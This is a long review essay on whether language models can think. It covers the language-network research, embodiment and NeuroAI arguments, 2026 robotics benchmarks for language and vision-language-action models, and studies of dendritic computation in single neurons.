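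In *Nature* in 2024, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded that in people, language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko, Nancy Kanwisher and others applied the distinction to machines in a second paper that year. They separated formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things such as reason or follow a situation. "The thimble held a gallon of milk" is grammatical, and a speaker with only formal competence would see nothing odd in it.

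Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had surprisingly good formal competence but unreliable functional competence. They suggested that a model might need separate mechanisms for the two to use language as people do. They said these mechanisms might emerge in training, so a text-trained model that learned to reason would not contradict their view.

Some remarks to journalists were blunter. Ivanova told the McGovern Institute (2023) that the models "don't know about the world" beyond what they can gather from how words go together, though they turned out to be able to gather a great deal that way. The researchers there also said language models could be intelligent, but in a different way from people. Kanwisher told Musser in 2024, "We shouldn't expect them to be able to think. They're language processors." The full Scientific American article uses Kanwisher's image of the brain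 as a Swiss Army knife and describes language models as a really great corkscrew.

Kanwisher's remark was wrong if it predicted that language models would fail at tasks people need thought for, since within three years they were helping to prove major theorems. But Kanwisher named no task, and may have meant only that what the models do should not count as thinking.

Fedorenko did make a forecast, and has said that it was wrong. In the MIT News article *The cost of thinking*, published in November 2025, she said that until recently she had been among those who accepted that networks were good at perception and language but thought networks that could reason were "a long ways off". Reasoning models then arrived sooner than she had expected. She had not claimed that a network would need a particular brain mechanism before it could reason.

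### What Benjamin Riley concluded from it

Benjamin Riley, a commentator who founded a venture called Cognitive Resonance, made the most sweeping form of the argument in The Verge's *Large language mistake* (November 2025). He argued that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their rivals are fundamentally models of language, and that because human thinking is largely independent of language, there is little reason to expect ever better language models to match human intelligence. In passages quoted in Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, Riley wrote that these systems emulate the communicative function of language, not thinking or reasoning, "no matter how many data centers we build", and that an AI system could remix what people know but would be "forever trapped in the vocabulary" of its training data.

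In *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, rollofthedice2 pointed out that Fedorenko's experiments do not imply that text is insufficient for learning to think, which Riley's argument required. The aphasia patients show only that language is not necessary for an adult to think. A patient's ability to play chess without words does not show what a network could learn from a million written chess games.

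The phrase "language model" makes it easy to confuse these models with the brain's language network. Fedorenko's language network is a set of brain areas that processes words, while other areas do arithmetic. A large language model learns from text, which contains the results of everything those other areas do. Suppose a document contains "37 × 48 =" and the next token is "1776". A model that predicts only that some four-digit number should follow might give the right one a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a penalty of 9.2. A model that can multiply might give it 99%, for a penalty of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, and the training rule doesn't limit what the model learns to grammar.

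A model with a low penalty may have memorized the answer rather than learned to multiply. Whether networks learn the procedure or only the results depends on their size, data and training. Researchers have to test them on new problems to find out, and can't predict the result from images of the human brain.

Riley's claim about reasoning was already doubtful when he published it, and the Riemann proof a year later makes it very hard to defend as a claim about ability. His claim about vocabulary may still turn out to be right. People had posed the Riemann hypothesis in terms that people had defined, so a proof of it does not show that a language model can come up with an important new concept and see why it matters.

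### Whether people need language to think

Lupyan and colleagues dispute the argument's premise. They think language contributes much more to human thought than brain imaging suggests, and that this is why text turned out to be such good training material.

Some of their evidence comes from people who got little language early in life. Deaf children without exposure to a sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with working out what others believe. Some patients with aphasia also do worse on reasoning tests that involve no words, and find it hard to attend to one feature at a time, such as the color that cherries and bricks share. Healthy adults find it harder to learn rules when experiments interfere with their use of language.

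The two accounts of aphasia are more compatible than they look. Strokes can also damage areas outside the language network, so a patient who reasons badly may have lost more than language. A surviving ability is therefore stronger evidence than a lost one, which favors Fedorenko. But a patient who loses language at sixty has already used it for decades. Lupyan and colleagues note that aphasia leaves the ability to judge other people's beliefs mostly intact, although children without language are slow to develop that ability. Language may help people develop an ability that they can later use without it, and a scan of an adult brain would not reveal this.

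Their explanation is that vocabulary preserves people's discoveries. Almost nobody could invent a system of exact numbers alone, but any child can learn the number words. Adults who never learned these words struggle to track exact quantities, even when everyone around them counts. Each language has thousands of such abstractions, and a network trained to predict text well will learn them, along with much of the structure of the world the text describes. It can even learn how colors or sounds relate to one another, and some facts about cause and effect, which many scientists had thought no passive observer could learn.

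They also predict that AI systems never trained on language will do well at the things animals do but struggle with analogies, with understanding other people's thoughts and with learning arbitrary new skills. A good test would be to compare how large networks trained with and without language perform on wordless versions of these tasks. That comparison has not yet settled the matter, so their claim that language is the key to general AI remains unproven, as does the claim that a body is.

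### Comparing the effort of people and models

Fedorenko's group then compared people with reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. For *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda and colleagues, 2025), the group gave the same problems to volunteers and to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. They timed the volunteers and counted the tokens the model wrote before answering, since its running time would depend mostly on the hardware.

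The seven tasks ranged from sums to the ARC challenge, which involves working out a rule from pairs of colored grids and applying it to a new one. For most of the tasks, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the number of problems and participants, such as 168 arithmetic problems with 60 participants and 32 syllogisms with 24. Within a task, the correlation between people's times and the model's token counts averaged 0.57, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in those times. Across tasks the correlation was 0.97, but this rests on only seven averages, with easy sums at one end and ARC at the other.

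Five other open models showed the same pattern, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends it to problems that require finding the best explanation for some facts. The pattern's meaning is less clear. Critics objected that two systems can behave alike but work differently, that a model's written steps may not reflect its actual computation, and that one model wrote long passages even about 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming only a similarity in behavior.

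Hu and Wang tested whether the models are just wordy. They ran two open models from OpenAI on six of the tasks and compared harder and easier versions of the same sums, for example with and without carrying a digit. The models produced more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Hu and Wang also cite an earlier experiment on models that learned by copying another model's written reasoning. These models still wrote long chains of steps, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they copied. The human-like pattern seems to come from practice on problems with checkable answers rather than from imitating written reasoning.

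The similarity does not hold for individual attempts. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalyzed the data on three of the tasks. On the ARC puzzles, the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. People who solved a given puzzle had usually spent longer on it than those who failed, partly because some of those who failed had given up early. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones and contained more phrases like "wait" and "hmm". The contrast was similar for intuitive judgments and less consistent for problems about relations. So people and models find roughly the same things hard, but people are better at telling when more thought will help. This fits the trouble AI agents have had abandoning bad research directions.

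A reasoning model's written steps often contain errors or nonsense even when its answer is right, so De Varda thinks the real computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the network, much as he believes people think without language. This conclusion is in tension with Riley's use of the laboratory's work. Lupyan and colleagues compare written steps to inner speech and point out that models do better on many tasks when they write out steps first. Both observations could be correct, because written steps can help a model without accurately recording what it computed.

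### What a model could know about grasping

The best current defense of grounding starts from the physical experience that text leaves out. Joe Paton, who directs the neuroscience program at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, asked in a statement for Fellous and colleagues how a language model could understand a word like "grasp" "if it has never grasped anything". Paton argues that intelligence evolved to control bodies in a changing physical world, while AI companies have their models passively absorb the statistics of a narrow kind of data. Others at the workshop hypothesized that general intelligence requires a body.

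The question is a good one, but the answer depends on what knowing a meaning requires. A language model can explain why people grasp an egg differently from a hammer, or what it is to grasp an argument. If knowing a word means using it correctly, that is most of what there is to know. If it includes being able to pick up the egg, a model can learn little of that from text. If it requires having felt the egg, a model's answers can't be evidence either way. As an example of what to build, Paton gave a robot that can crack an egg and separate the yolk from the white, and he doubted that larger and better datasets alone would be enough.

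People born blind are a partial comparison for language models. They know a good deal about what things look like, and much of this knowledge must come from what others say. Lupyan and colleagues recommend a review that draws parallels between this knowledge and that of language models. Blind people can touch and hear, so they do not lack grounding, but they show that words can convey facts about a sense the listener lacks.

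Language models have had mixed results on tests of physical common sense. PIQA, a test from 2019, consists of practical questions with two possible answers, such as whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick. People get about 95% right. The best models at its release got 77%, and GPT-3 got about 83% a year later, although OpenAI warned that some of the questions may have leaked into its training data. One task in de Varda's study uses 144 short stories to test intuitive judgments about causes. In Wang's reanalysis, DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the extra training in reasoning, got almost none of them right, while all six reasoning models got some right and some wrong. Fellous and colleagues blame training on text alone for making language models fragile under systematic testing.

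A model's success is clear evidence that text alone is enough only if the model was trained on nothing else. GPT-3 was trained only on text, but GPT-4, which passed Zador's spaghetti test, could also accept images. The leading models of 2026 have trained on pictures as well as text, and some on sound and video. A defender of grounding can fairly argue that developers added some of what was missing according to the theory.

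DeepSeek-R1 is a better test, because it can neither see nor hear. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* reports that R1 was built from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in many languages, and that it beat the human average on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Its training text included computer code, which spells out procedures far more exactly than ordinary prose does, and during reinforcement learning it received feedback on which of its answers were right. Marking an algebra problem right or wrong involves no body and no perception of the physical world, so if such feedback counts as sufficient grounding, the original claim has lost most of its content.

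R1 therefore refutes Zador's old prediction without using images. It doesn't refute his newer claim, since a model that passes a medical exam may still be unable to tie a shoelace. Riley can't defend his prediction by pointing to image input, because he named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as the systems that would never reason, and all three could already take images when he wrote.

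## The NeuroAI program and the embodied Turing test

Zador's view that language is only a small part of intelligence was already the basis of a research program when ChatGPT appeared. A few weeks earlier, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) had proposed that AI researchers work toward human-level intelligence by starting with animal intelligence. *Nature Communications* published the paper in 2023. Most of its 27 authors were neuroscientists, but they included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, and Jeff Hawkins, whose theory of the cortex also starts from movement.

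"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" pointed out that a program could beat anyone at chess, but nobody had built an effective system that could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set and put out the pieces. Nor could any machine forage for berries or care for young. The paper called it "quite likely" that AI would need new ideas from natural intelligence to overcome such limits.

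### Moravec's argument

The premise comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noticed in the 1980s that computers could play checkers like adults but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec argued in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that people use their senses to guide movement effortlessly because evolution has been improving these sensorimotor skills in animals for hundreds of millions of years. Moravec called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and believed it works only because the older, mostly unconscious skills support it.

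Zador and colleagues inferred that most of the work of building general AI is matching what animals can perceive and do, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be "considerably smaller". By their dates, sensorimotor abilities took about 5,000 times as long to evolve as abstract thought.

But how long something took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. No animal has evolved a radio transmitter, yet people built one within a few decades of predicting radio waves.

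Moravec's argument also combines two claims that need separate evidence: that sensorimotor skill is hard for machines, and that abstract reasoning depends on it, so a machine must acquire it first. The first claim alone suggests the opposite order. If abstract thought is a thin layer that evolution added quickly, and a machine can have it without the layers below, engineers should expect to automate it first because it is easier. The NeuroAI program's conclusion that AI should begin with animals therefore depends on the second claim.

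### An artificial beaver and an artificial squirrel

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Zador and colleagues objected that a judge learns little from conversation about how well a machine can perceive and act. They proposed an "embodied Turing test" with a version for each species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. A model, whether a robot or a simulation, passes if its behavior is indistinguishable from the living animal's. In 2022, they wrote that no AI system was close.

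They suggested working up through the species that neuroscientists study most, from worms to flies, fish, rodents and primates. Even a worm moves toward food and away from threats, combines information from several senses and weighs risks against rewards. Fish and mammals build on these abilities and add new strategies. At each stage, researchers could define the target behavior by tracking real animals on video, and use recordings of neurons to guide the design of the controller. They hoped that once a system reproduced one species faithfully, adapting it to others, "and even to humans", might be straightforward.

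The proposal doesn't specify who would judge the test or for how long. Most people can recognize an odd reply in a conversation, but few could tell whether a beaver was placing its sticks oddly, so in practice researchers would have to compare statistics of movement. The paper also uses two different standards. The abstract requires only skill "akin to" the animal's, which a machine could exceed, while the stricter standard, that the machine pass for the animal, would fail a robot for building a better dam than any beaver. An engineer who wants a useful robot has reason to care about its skill, but not about whether it meets the stricter standard.

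Part of the case for studying animals was energy efficiency. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts and would need some 5,700 years to use as much. The difference is real, even though a company has to train each model only once.

### Simulated rats and flies

The Harvard laboratory of Bence Ölveczky, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, built the best-known artificial rodent with Google DeepMind. In *Nature* in 2024, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues described a simulated rat skeleton with 38 movements that a network could control. They had filmed freely moving rats for roughly 600 hours while recording their brain activity. At each moment, the network received the state of the simulated body and the path a real rat's body took next, and output the forces to apply at the joints. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for staying close to the real rat's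 posture.

The virtual rat learned to walk, rear and groom convincingly, including movements from recordings it had not trained on. Aldarondo and colleagues then compared the network's activity with that of neurons in two movement areas of the rats' brains. The network's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any measurement of the rats' movements did, which suggests that those areas also work out what forces will produce a wanted movement.

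In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a whole-body model of the fruit fly in *Nature*. They built it from microscope images, with 67 rigid parts that can move relative to one another in 102 ways. They also modeled the force of the air on the wings and the grip of the feet. Networks trained on the paths of real flies could make the model walk and fly in response to steering commands. With simulated eyes and a second network to steer, the model fly could keep its height over bumpy ground and follow a winding trench without hitting the walls.

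Neither animal passes the embodied Turing test. The virtual rat copies a path that a live rat has already chosen, so it never has to decide whether to explore, eat or flee. The fly can walk and fly on command, but a real fly also courts, fights, feeds and lays eggs. Simulated *C. elegans* worms, the first stage of the proposed route, can wriggle toward an attractive chemical, which is a small part of what the real worm does. Nobody has yet reported an artificial animal of any species whose behavior is indistinguishable from a live one's across its normal range.

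Ordinary artificial neural networks, trained with standard deep learning methods, also control the simulated rat and fly. Biologists supplied the bodies and the recorded movements. The results have so far been more useful for interpreting brain recordings than for building better AI.

Newer work tries to use a real fly's wiring to control a simulated body. In a statement for the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, describes a plan to connect a simulated nervous system to an extended version of Vaxenburg's fly. Researchers now have complete maps of the connections in a fly's brain and in its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In a 2025 study, simulations based on such a map produced the rhythms that drive a fly's legs. Brunton called this a proof of principle, but the simulated nervous system had not yet been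 connected to the body.

### What robots could do by late 2026

Commercial robots have advanced without starting with worms and flies. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Parada (2026) presents it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable model of this kind.

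Google tested a humanoid robot from Apptronik on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers. One model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line.

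If the 96% refers to single brackets, the robot would complete a set of ten without a mistake only about two times in three. A factory is also easier for a robot than a home, because the brackets are rigid, the bins stay in place, and no child or dog walks past.

Household jobs are closer to the skills that Zador and colleagues had in mind. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced Google's earlier model, which could control a whole humanoid. With simple grippers on a pair of arms, it succeeded in 74% to 90% of attempts, depending on the type of task, but it did much worse at most jobs that needed five fingers. The table combines the five-finger results from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* with some results for the newer model from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

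| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |
| Tying a trash bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% |
| Handling a ziplock bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 40% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Moving a hanging mug to a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% (earlier model: 29%) |
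| Sweeping trash into a dustpan with a brush | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% (earlier model: 0%) |

Google chose the tasks and ran these tests in its own laboratories. The difference between the two light bulb tasks is typical of robotic manipulation. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the thread first, and a small error at the start ruins the rest of the attempt.

General-purpose language models can also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave such models a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried each task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

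OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. On the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts. Across all the models, the robots put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine.

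A simulator only approximates how objects slip, bend and stick, so some of these successes might not carry over to a real robot, and the simulator may have caused some of the failures. Some of the scoring was also lenient. On the piano, only the last key presses had to match the melody, so a robot could hit wrong notes first and still succeed. Robot makers have released videos of real humanoids loading dishwashers, but a video of one success doesn't show how many attempts failed.

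The robotics company XDOF tested Astra on real robots, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Astra controlled two-armed robots through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for the version from two months earlier. The new version tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts. Two years after Zador tested a language model's knowledge with a question about shoelaces, a language model could tie a knot. However, the robots worked at fixed stations, so the test left out walking, balance and finding the rope.

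### Which ability came first

The claim that sensorimotor skill is hard for AI has held up well. By the end of 2026, AI had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem but rarely got a plate into a simulated dishwasher, a task most four-year-olds can do. This is much what Moravec would have expected. Zador's 2019 remark that nobody could build a machine to load a dishwasher was still closer to the truth than most statements about AI from that year.

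The difficulty may not last much longer, though. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, tracks tasks on five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Most tasks on real robots remained unsolved, and the robots were slow. The claim about difficulty had no end date, so if robots caught up in 2028, it would still have been right for forty years.

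AI reached advanced mathematics without first matching a mouse, which counts strongly against the claim about order. By November 2026, according to Playground, language models held the first two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. This made it harder to argue, as one still could that summer, that reasoning and movement were separate problems and that dedicated robot models would solve movement.

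*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an early example. OpenAI released the first Astra in September as a general-purpose model that was unusually good at using a computer, including for three-dimensional design. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth try, the result was very good. The model's skill with the arm came after its abstract skills and seems to have benefited from them, the reverse of the order that Zador and colleagues proposed.

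They could say in their defense that they expected the step to human-level intelligence to be small only after AI had matched animals. No AI has matched an animal, so nobody has tested this. It may never get a clean test, because engineers who build an artificial squirrel will probably start from a system that can already reason.

The other defense is that language models do rely on old sensorimotor knowledge, which they get from text written by people with bodies. Moravec could then be right about how abstract thought arose in people. But if text supplies what a machine needs, the practical conclusion no longer follows, because engineers don't have to build animal-level intelligence first.

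AI still lacks some human abilities, but the known failures don't seem to come from a missing sensorimotor foundation. For example, it is hard to see how being able to climb a tree would help an AI agent choose better research questions.

### The hypothesis that intelligence needs a body

Several people who co-wrote the 2022 paper took part in the August 2025 workshop that led to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report published in January 2026. It contains chapters by working groups on topics such as robotics, language and learning, followed by personal statements. The embodiment group went further than the 2022 paper by hypothesizing that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though it may not be sufficient. The group wrote that language models "may already be showing" what it called simulated general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to the actual kind.

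The main argument is that the only examples of intelligence everyone agrees on, humans and some other animals, have bodies. Brunton makes the same argument in the statement about the fly. The argument is a reasonable source of a hypothesis but very weak evidence for it. All the agreed examples also consist of cells, have parents and need water, and few people think that an intelligent machine must have parents. These examples don't show whether intelligence is possible without a body.

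The argument also depends on the word "agreed". Language models are missing from the list because people disagree about whether they are intelligent, and one common reason for denying it is that they lack bodies. If disputed cases don't count, the list will contain only embodied examples for as long as anyone holds the view that the list is supposed to support.

The group added that intelligence is better understood as adaptive behavior that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. This definition counts an octopus as intelligent, which seems right, but it excludes a program that proves theorems and doesn't reproduce. The need for a body therefore follows largely from the definition.

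Its better argument is that an agent that acts can find out what its actions cause, while one that only observes has to guess causes from correlations. The agent also gets immediate feedback when it is wrong, and its experience comes with rewards and punishments that matter to it. This is a good reason to expect a body to help with learning, particularly about the physical world. It doesn't show that a body is necessary, because a model that writes code, runs it and reads the error message also finds out what its actions cause.

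That example raises the problem of what counts as a body. Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system as autonomous and in continuous feedback with an environment, which it senses and acts on. It must also have a physical form and an identity that persists through time. The system may be simulated. A coding agent meets only some of these conditions. Relaxing more of them makes it easier for a language model to qualify, and the hypothesis then rules out less.

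The contrast between simulated and actual intelligence is even harder to test, because the report names no task that a system with only simulated intelligence must fail. Intelligence seems closer to calculation, where a simulation gives the same answer as the real thing, than to a storm, where a simulation makes nobody wet. A proof that passes a proof checker, for example, is valid whichever kind of intelligence produced it. The contrast also fits badly with the embodied Turing test, which a simulated animal can pass on behavior alone.

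Under the hypothesis, Astra running on a server would presumably have simulated general intelligence at best. When an engineer connects it to a robot arm, it senses an environment and acts on it. If the connection makes its intelligence actual, then plugging in a cable did so without changing any ability Astra already had. If the connection is not enough, because Astra did not grow up with the arm or does not persist as one individual, then those conditions are the ones that matter, and the hypothesis should include them.

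Researchers could test a more modest version by training two large models on the same text, letting one of them also control robots for a long time, and comparing the two on problems that don't involve movement. If a body is necessary for general intelligence, the model without one should stop improving on some of these problems, however much more text it gets. If a body merely helps, both should keep improving, but the one that controlled robots should need less text.

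Some participants made claims that later events could contradict. Seong Jong Yoo, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, reported a growing consensus that language models were nearing a plateau because they lacked embodiment. Language models' mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against that. Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote that real artificial intelligence needs a model of the world, which large language models lack. The report's introduction, however, says that they seem to have one, though not everyone agrees.

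The robotics group wrote that neither language models nor vision-language-action models were "a silver bullet for robotics", since they work in separate turns while a robot needs continuous control in real time. Ten months later, language models had overtaken the alternatives and led Playground's ranking. They were slow, which gives the objection some support.

Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, predicts that the first genuinely human-like AI systems will appear by the mid-2030s and that "they will not be LLMs". This is the most useful prediction because it has a date. Kanan thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" now covers both machines that can do most paid work and machines with minds like ours, and expects language models to deliver only something like the first. In Kanan's view, the second would need continual learning and some form of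 embodiment. Even in the mid-2030s, people may disagree about whether the prediction came true, because today's language models already learn from images and practice as well as text, and some have begun to move robot arms.

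## The argument from dendrites and single-neuron complexity

The models that proved theorems and moved robot arms in 2026 are built largely from point neurons, units that add up weighted inputs and pass the total through one simple function. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the forerunner of these units in 1943 as a description of real nerve cells. The science historian Matthew Cobb called it "complete rubbish" as a description of biology in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Few neuroscientists would defend it as accurate, but it is less clear that AI loses anything by leaving out the rest of the neuron.

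### What a branch can do

Most cells in the cortex are pyramidal neurons, which receive thousands of inputs on their dendrites. Inputs close to the cell body add up much as they do in a point neuron. The great majority arrive farther out, where a single input hardly affects the cell. But if enough inputs reach the same distant branch together, the branch produces its own spike. Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, describe each of these branches as a separate computing unit.

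Much of the complexity of dendrites comes from NMDA receptors, channels at the synapse that let little current through until the voltage around them has risen. Nearby synapses raise that voltage when they are active, so the effect of one synapse depends on its neighbors. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, which lets a dendritic branch combine inputs that arrive at slightly different times.

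Different branches can receive different kinds of information. In the large pyramidal cells of layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex, the lower branches get mostly local signals, while the upper ones get signals from distant areas. A spike on a lower branch can keep the cell close to firing for up to half a second, so one set of inputs can change how the cell responds to another.

The standard example of what this makes possible is exclusive-or, which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both. Suppose a point neuron gives inputs A and B the weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and fires when the total is above zero. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

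- Neither input: b ≤ 0
- A alone: w₁ + b > 0
- B alone: w₂ + b > 0
- Both inputs: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large, and so also above zero. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work.

A neuron with two dendritic branches can compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs, A and B, is 1. One branch gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and the other does the reverse. Each branch turns a negative total into zero, and the cell body adds the results.

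| A | B | First branch | Second branch | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each branch in this example is a point neuron, and so is the cell body, which means that three point neurons, two of them feeding the third, give exactly the same answers. A very small network can therefore compute exclusive-or easily, although a single point neuron can't. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel similarly found in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal neuron's output took a network of at least two layers, one for the branches and one for the cell body.

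Some human neurons may be able to compute exclusive-or with a single dendritic branch. Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from dendrites in slices of human brain tissue and found a kind of spike that nobody had seen there before. The dendrites still fired when the researchers kept sodium out, but stopped when they blocked calcium (Medical Xpress, 2020). The spikes were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and shrank when it was stronger. If each of two inputs is just strong enough on its own, the branch could therefore respond strongly to either one alone but weakly to both together, as exclusive-or requires.

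The exclusive-or result came from a computer model based on these recordings, and no one observed a living cell solving the problem. Matthew Larkum, whose laboratory did the work, said in remarks reprinted by the Einstein Center for Neurosciences Berlin that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species. He added that researchers lacked information about how the dendrites operate when the whole brain is active. According to Gizmodo, the researchers also suggested that artificial networks could use such spikes to simplify calculations. This is a modest claim about efficiency, since an engineer can get the same effect by giving a point neuron a function that rises and then falls.

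### Imitating one neuron with a deep network

In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tried to measure how complex a whole neuron is by looking for the smallest artificial network they could train to imitate one. Their paper appeared in *Neuron* and became the first chapter of Beniaguev's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*.

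The neuron was a simulated layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat, with realistic branches and ion channels. The researchers sent random inputs to synapses all over the cell for more than 200 hours of simulated time. For each millisecond, the artificial network received the recent inputs and had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike.

The cell fired about once a second, so a network that always predicted silence would be right 99.9% of the time. The researchers instead measured how often the network rated a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a randomly chosen millisecond without. Always predicting silence can't raise this score above the 0.5 expected from guessing. To count as imitating the pyramidal cell, a network had to score 0.991.

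| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it | Input history it used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model that adds up inputs and fires at a threshold | 1 hidden layer with 1 unit | 80 ms | 0.997 |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer with 128 units | 43 ms | 0.9913 |
| Complete pyramidal cell | 7 hidden layers with 128 channels each | 153 ms | 0.9911 |

The researchers trained 75 networks on the complete cell, and those that passed had between five and eight layers. They then removed the NMDA receptors, kept the other excitatory receptors, and increased the input so that the cell fired about as often as before. One hidden layer was enough to imitate this version. The cell also became easier to imitate when they confined the synapses to part of the dendritic tree, so the need for more layers seems to come from NMDA receptors and branching together.

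The seven-layer network also handled clustered and synchronized inputs, though it had been trained only on scattered ones. This suggests it had learned how the cell works in general. But the study compared one model with another, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). Nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a real neuron, which may be more complex than the simulation.

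### Why a thousand units is not a multiplier

Seven layers of 128 units make 896 in total. The researchers' institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, gives the number as 600 to 900, and Quanta Magazine rounded it to about 1,000. In *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*, published in Nautilus, Jim Davies suggested thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks in their own right. If that were true, he wrote, the brain's computational capabilities would be "much greater than we'd thought".

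A forum discussion titled *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* began with the same idea. The original poster thought that people might be underestimating animal brains by a factor of up to 1,000, and that human-level AI might therefore be further off. After other participants raised several good objections, the poster eventually settled on a factor of 10 as a more reasonable guess.

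One objection was that nobody had tested how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial one, and that number might be large too. A cell that communicates in spikes would have trouble outputting exactly 0.605, for example. The experiment also covered only a single cell. Imitating a thousand connected cells might take far fewer than a thousand times as many artificial units as imitating one, because much of what each cell does may make no difference to the group.

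A system can also be hard to imitate for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. One participant noted that a transistor in a digital chip only has to be on or off, yet describing it accurately takes three equations with 22 parameters. Predicting exactly where a falling leaf will land takes a great deal of computing, but that doesn't make the leaf useful as a computer.

Researchers usually compare the size of brains and artificial networks by counting synapses and weights, rather than neurons and units. A neuron with 10,000 synapses already counts as 10,000 in such a comparison, so treating each neuron as a thousand units, even if correct, does not make the brain a thousand times larger.

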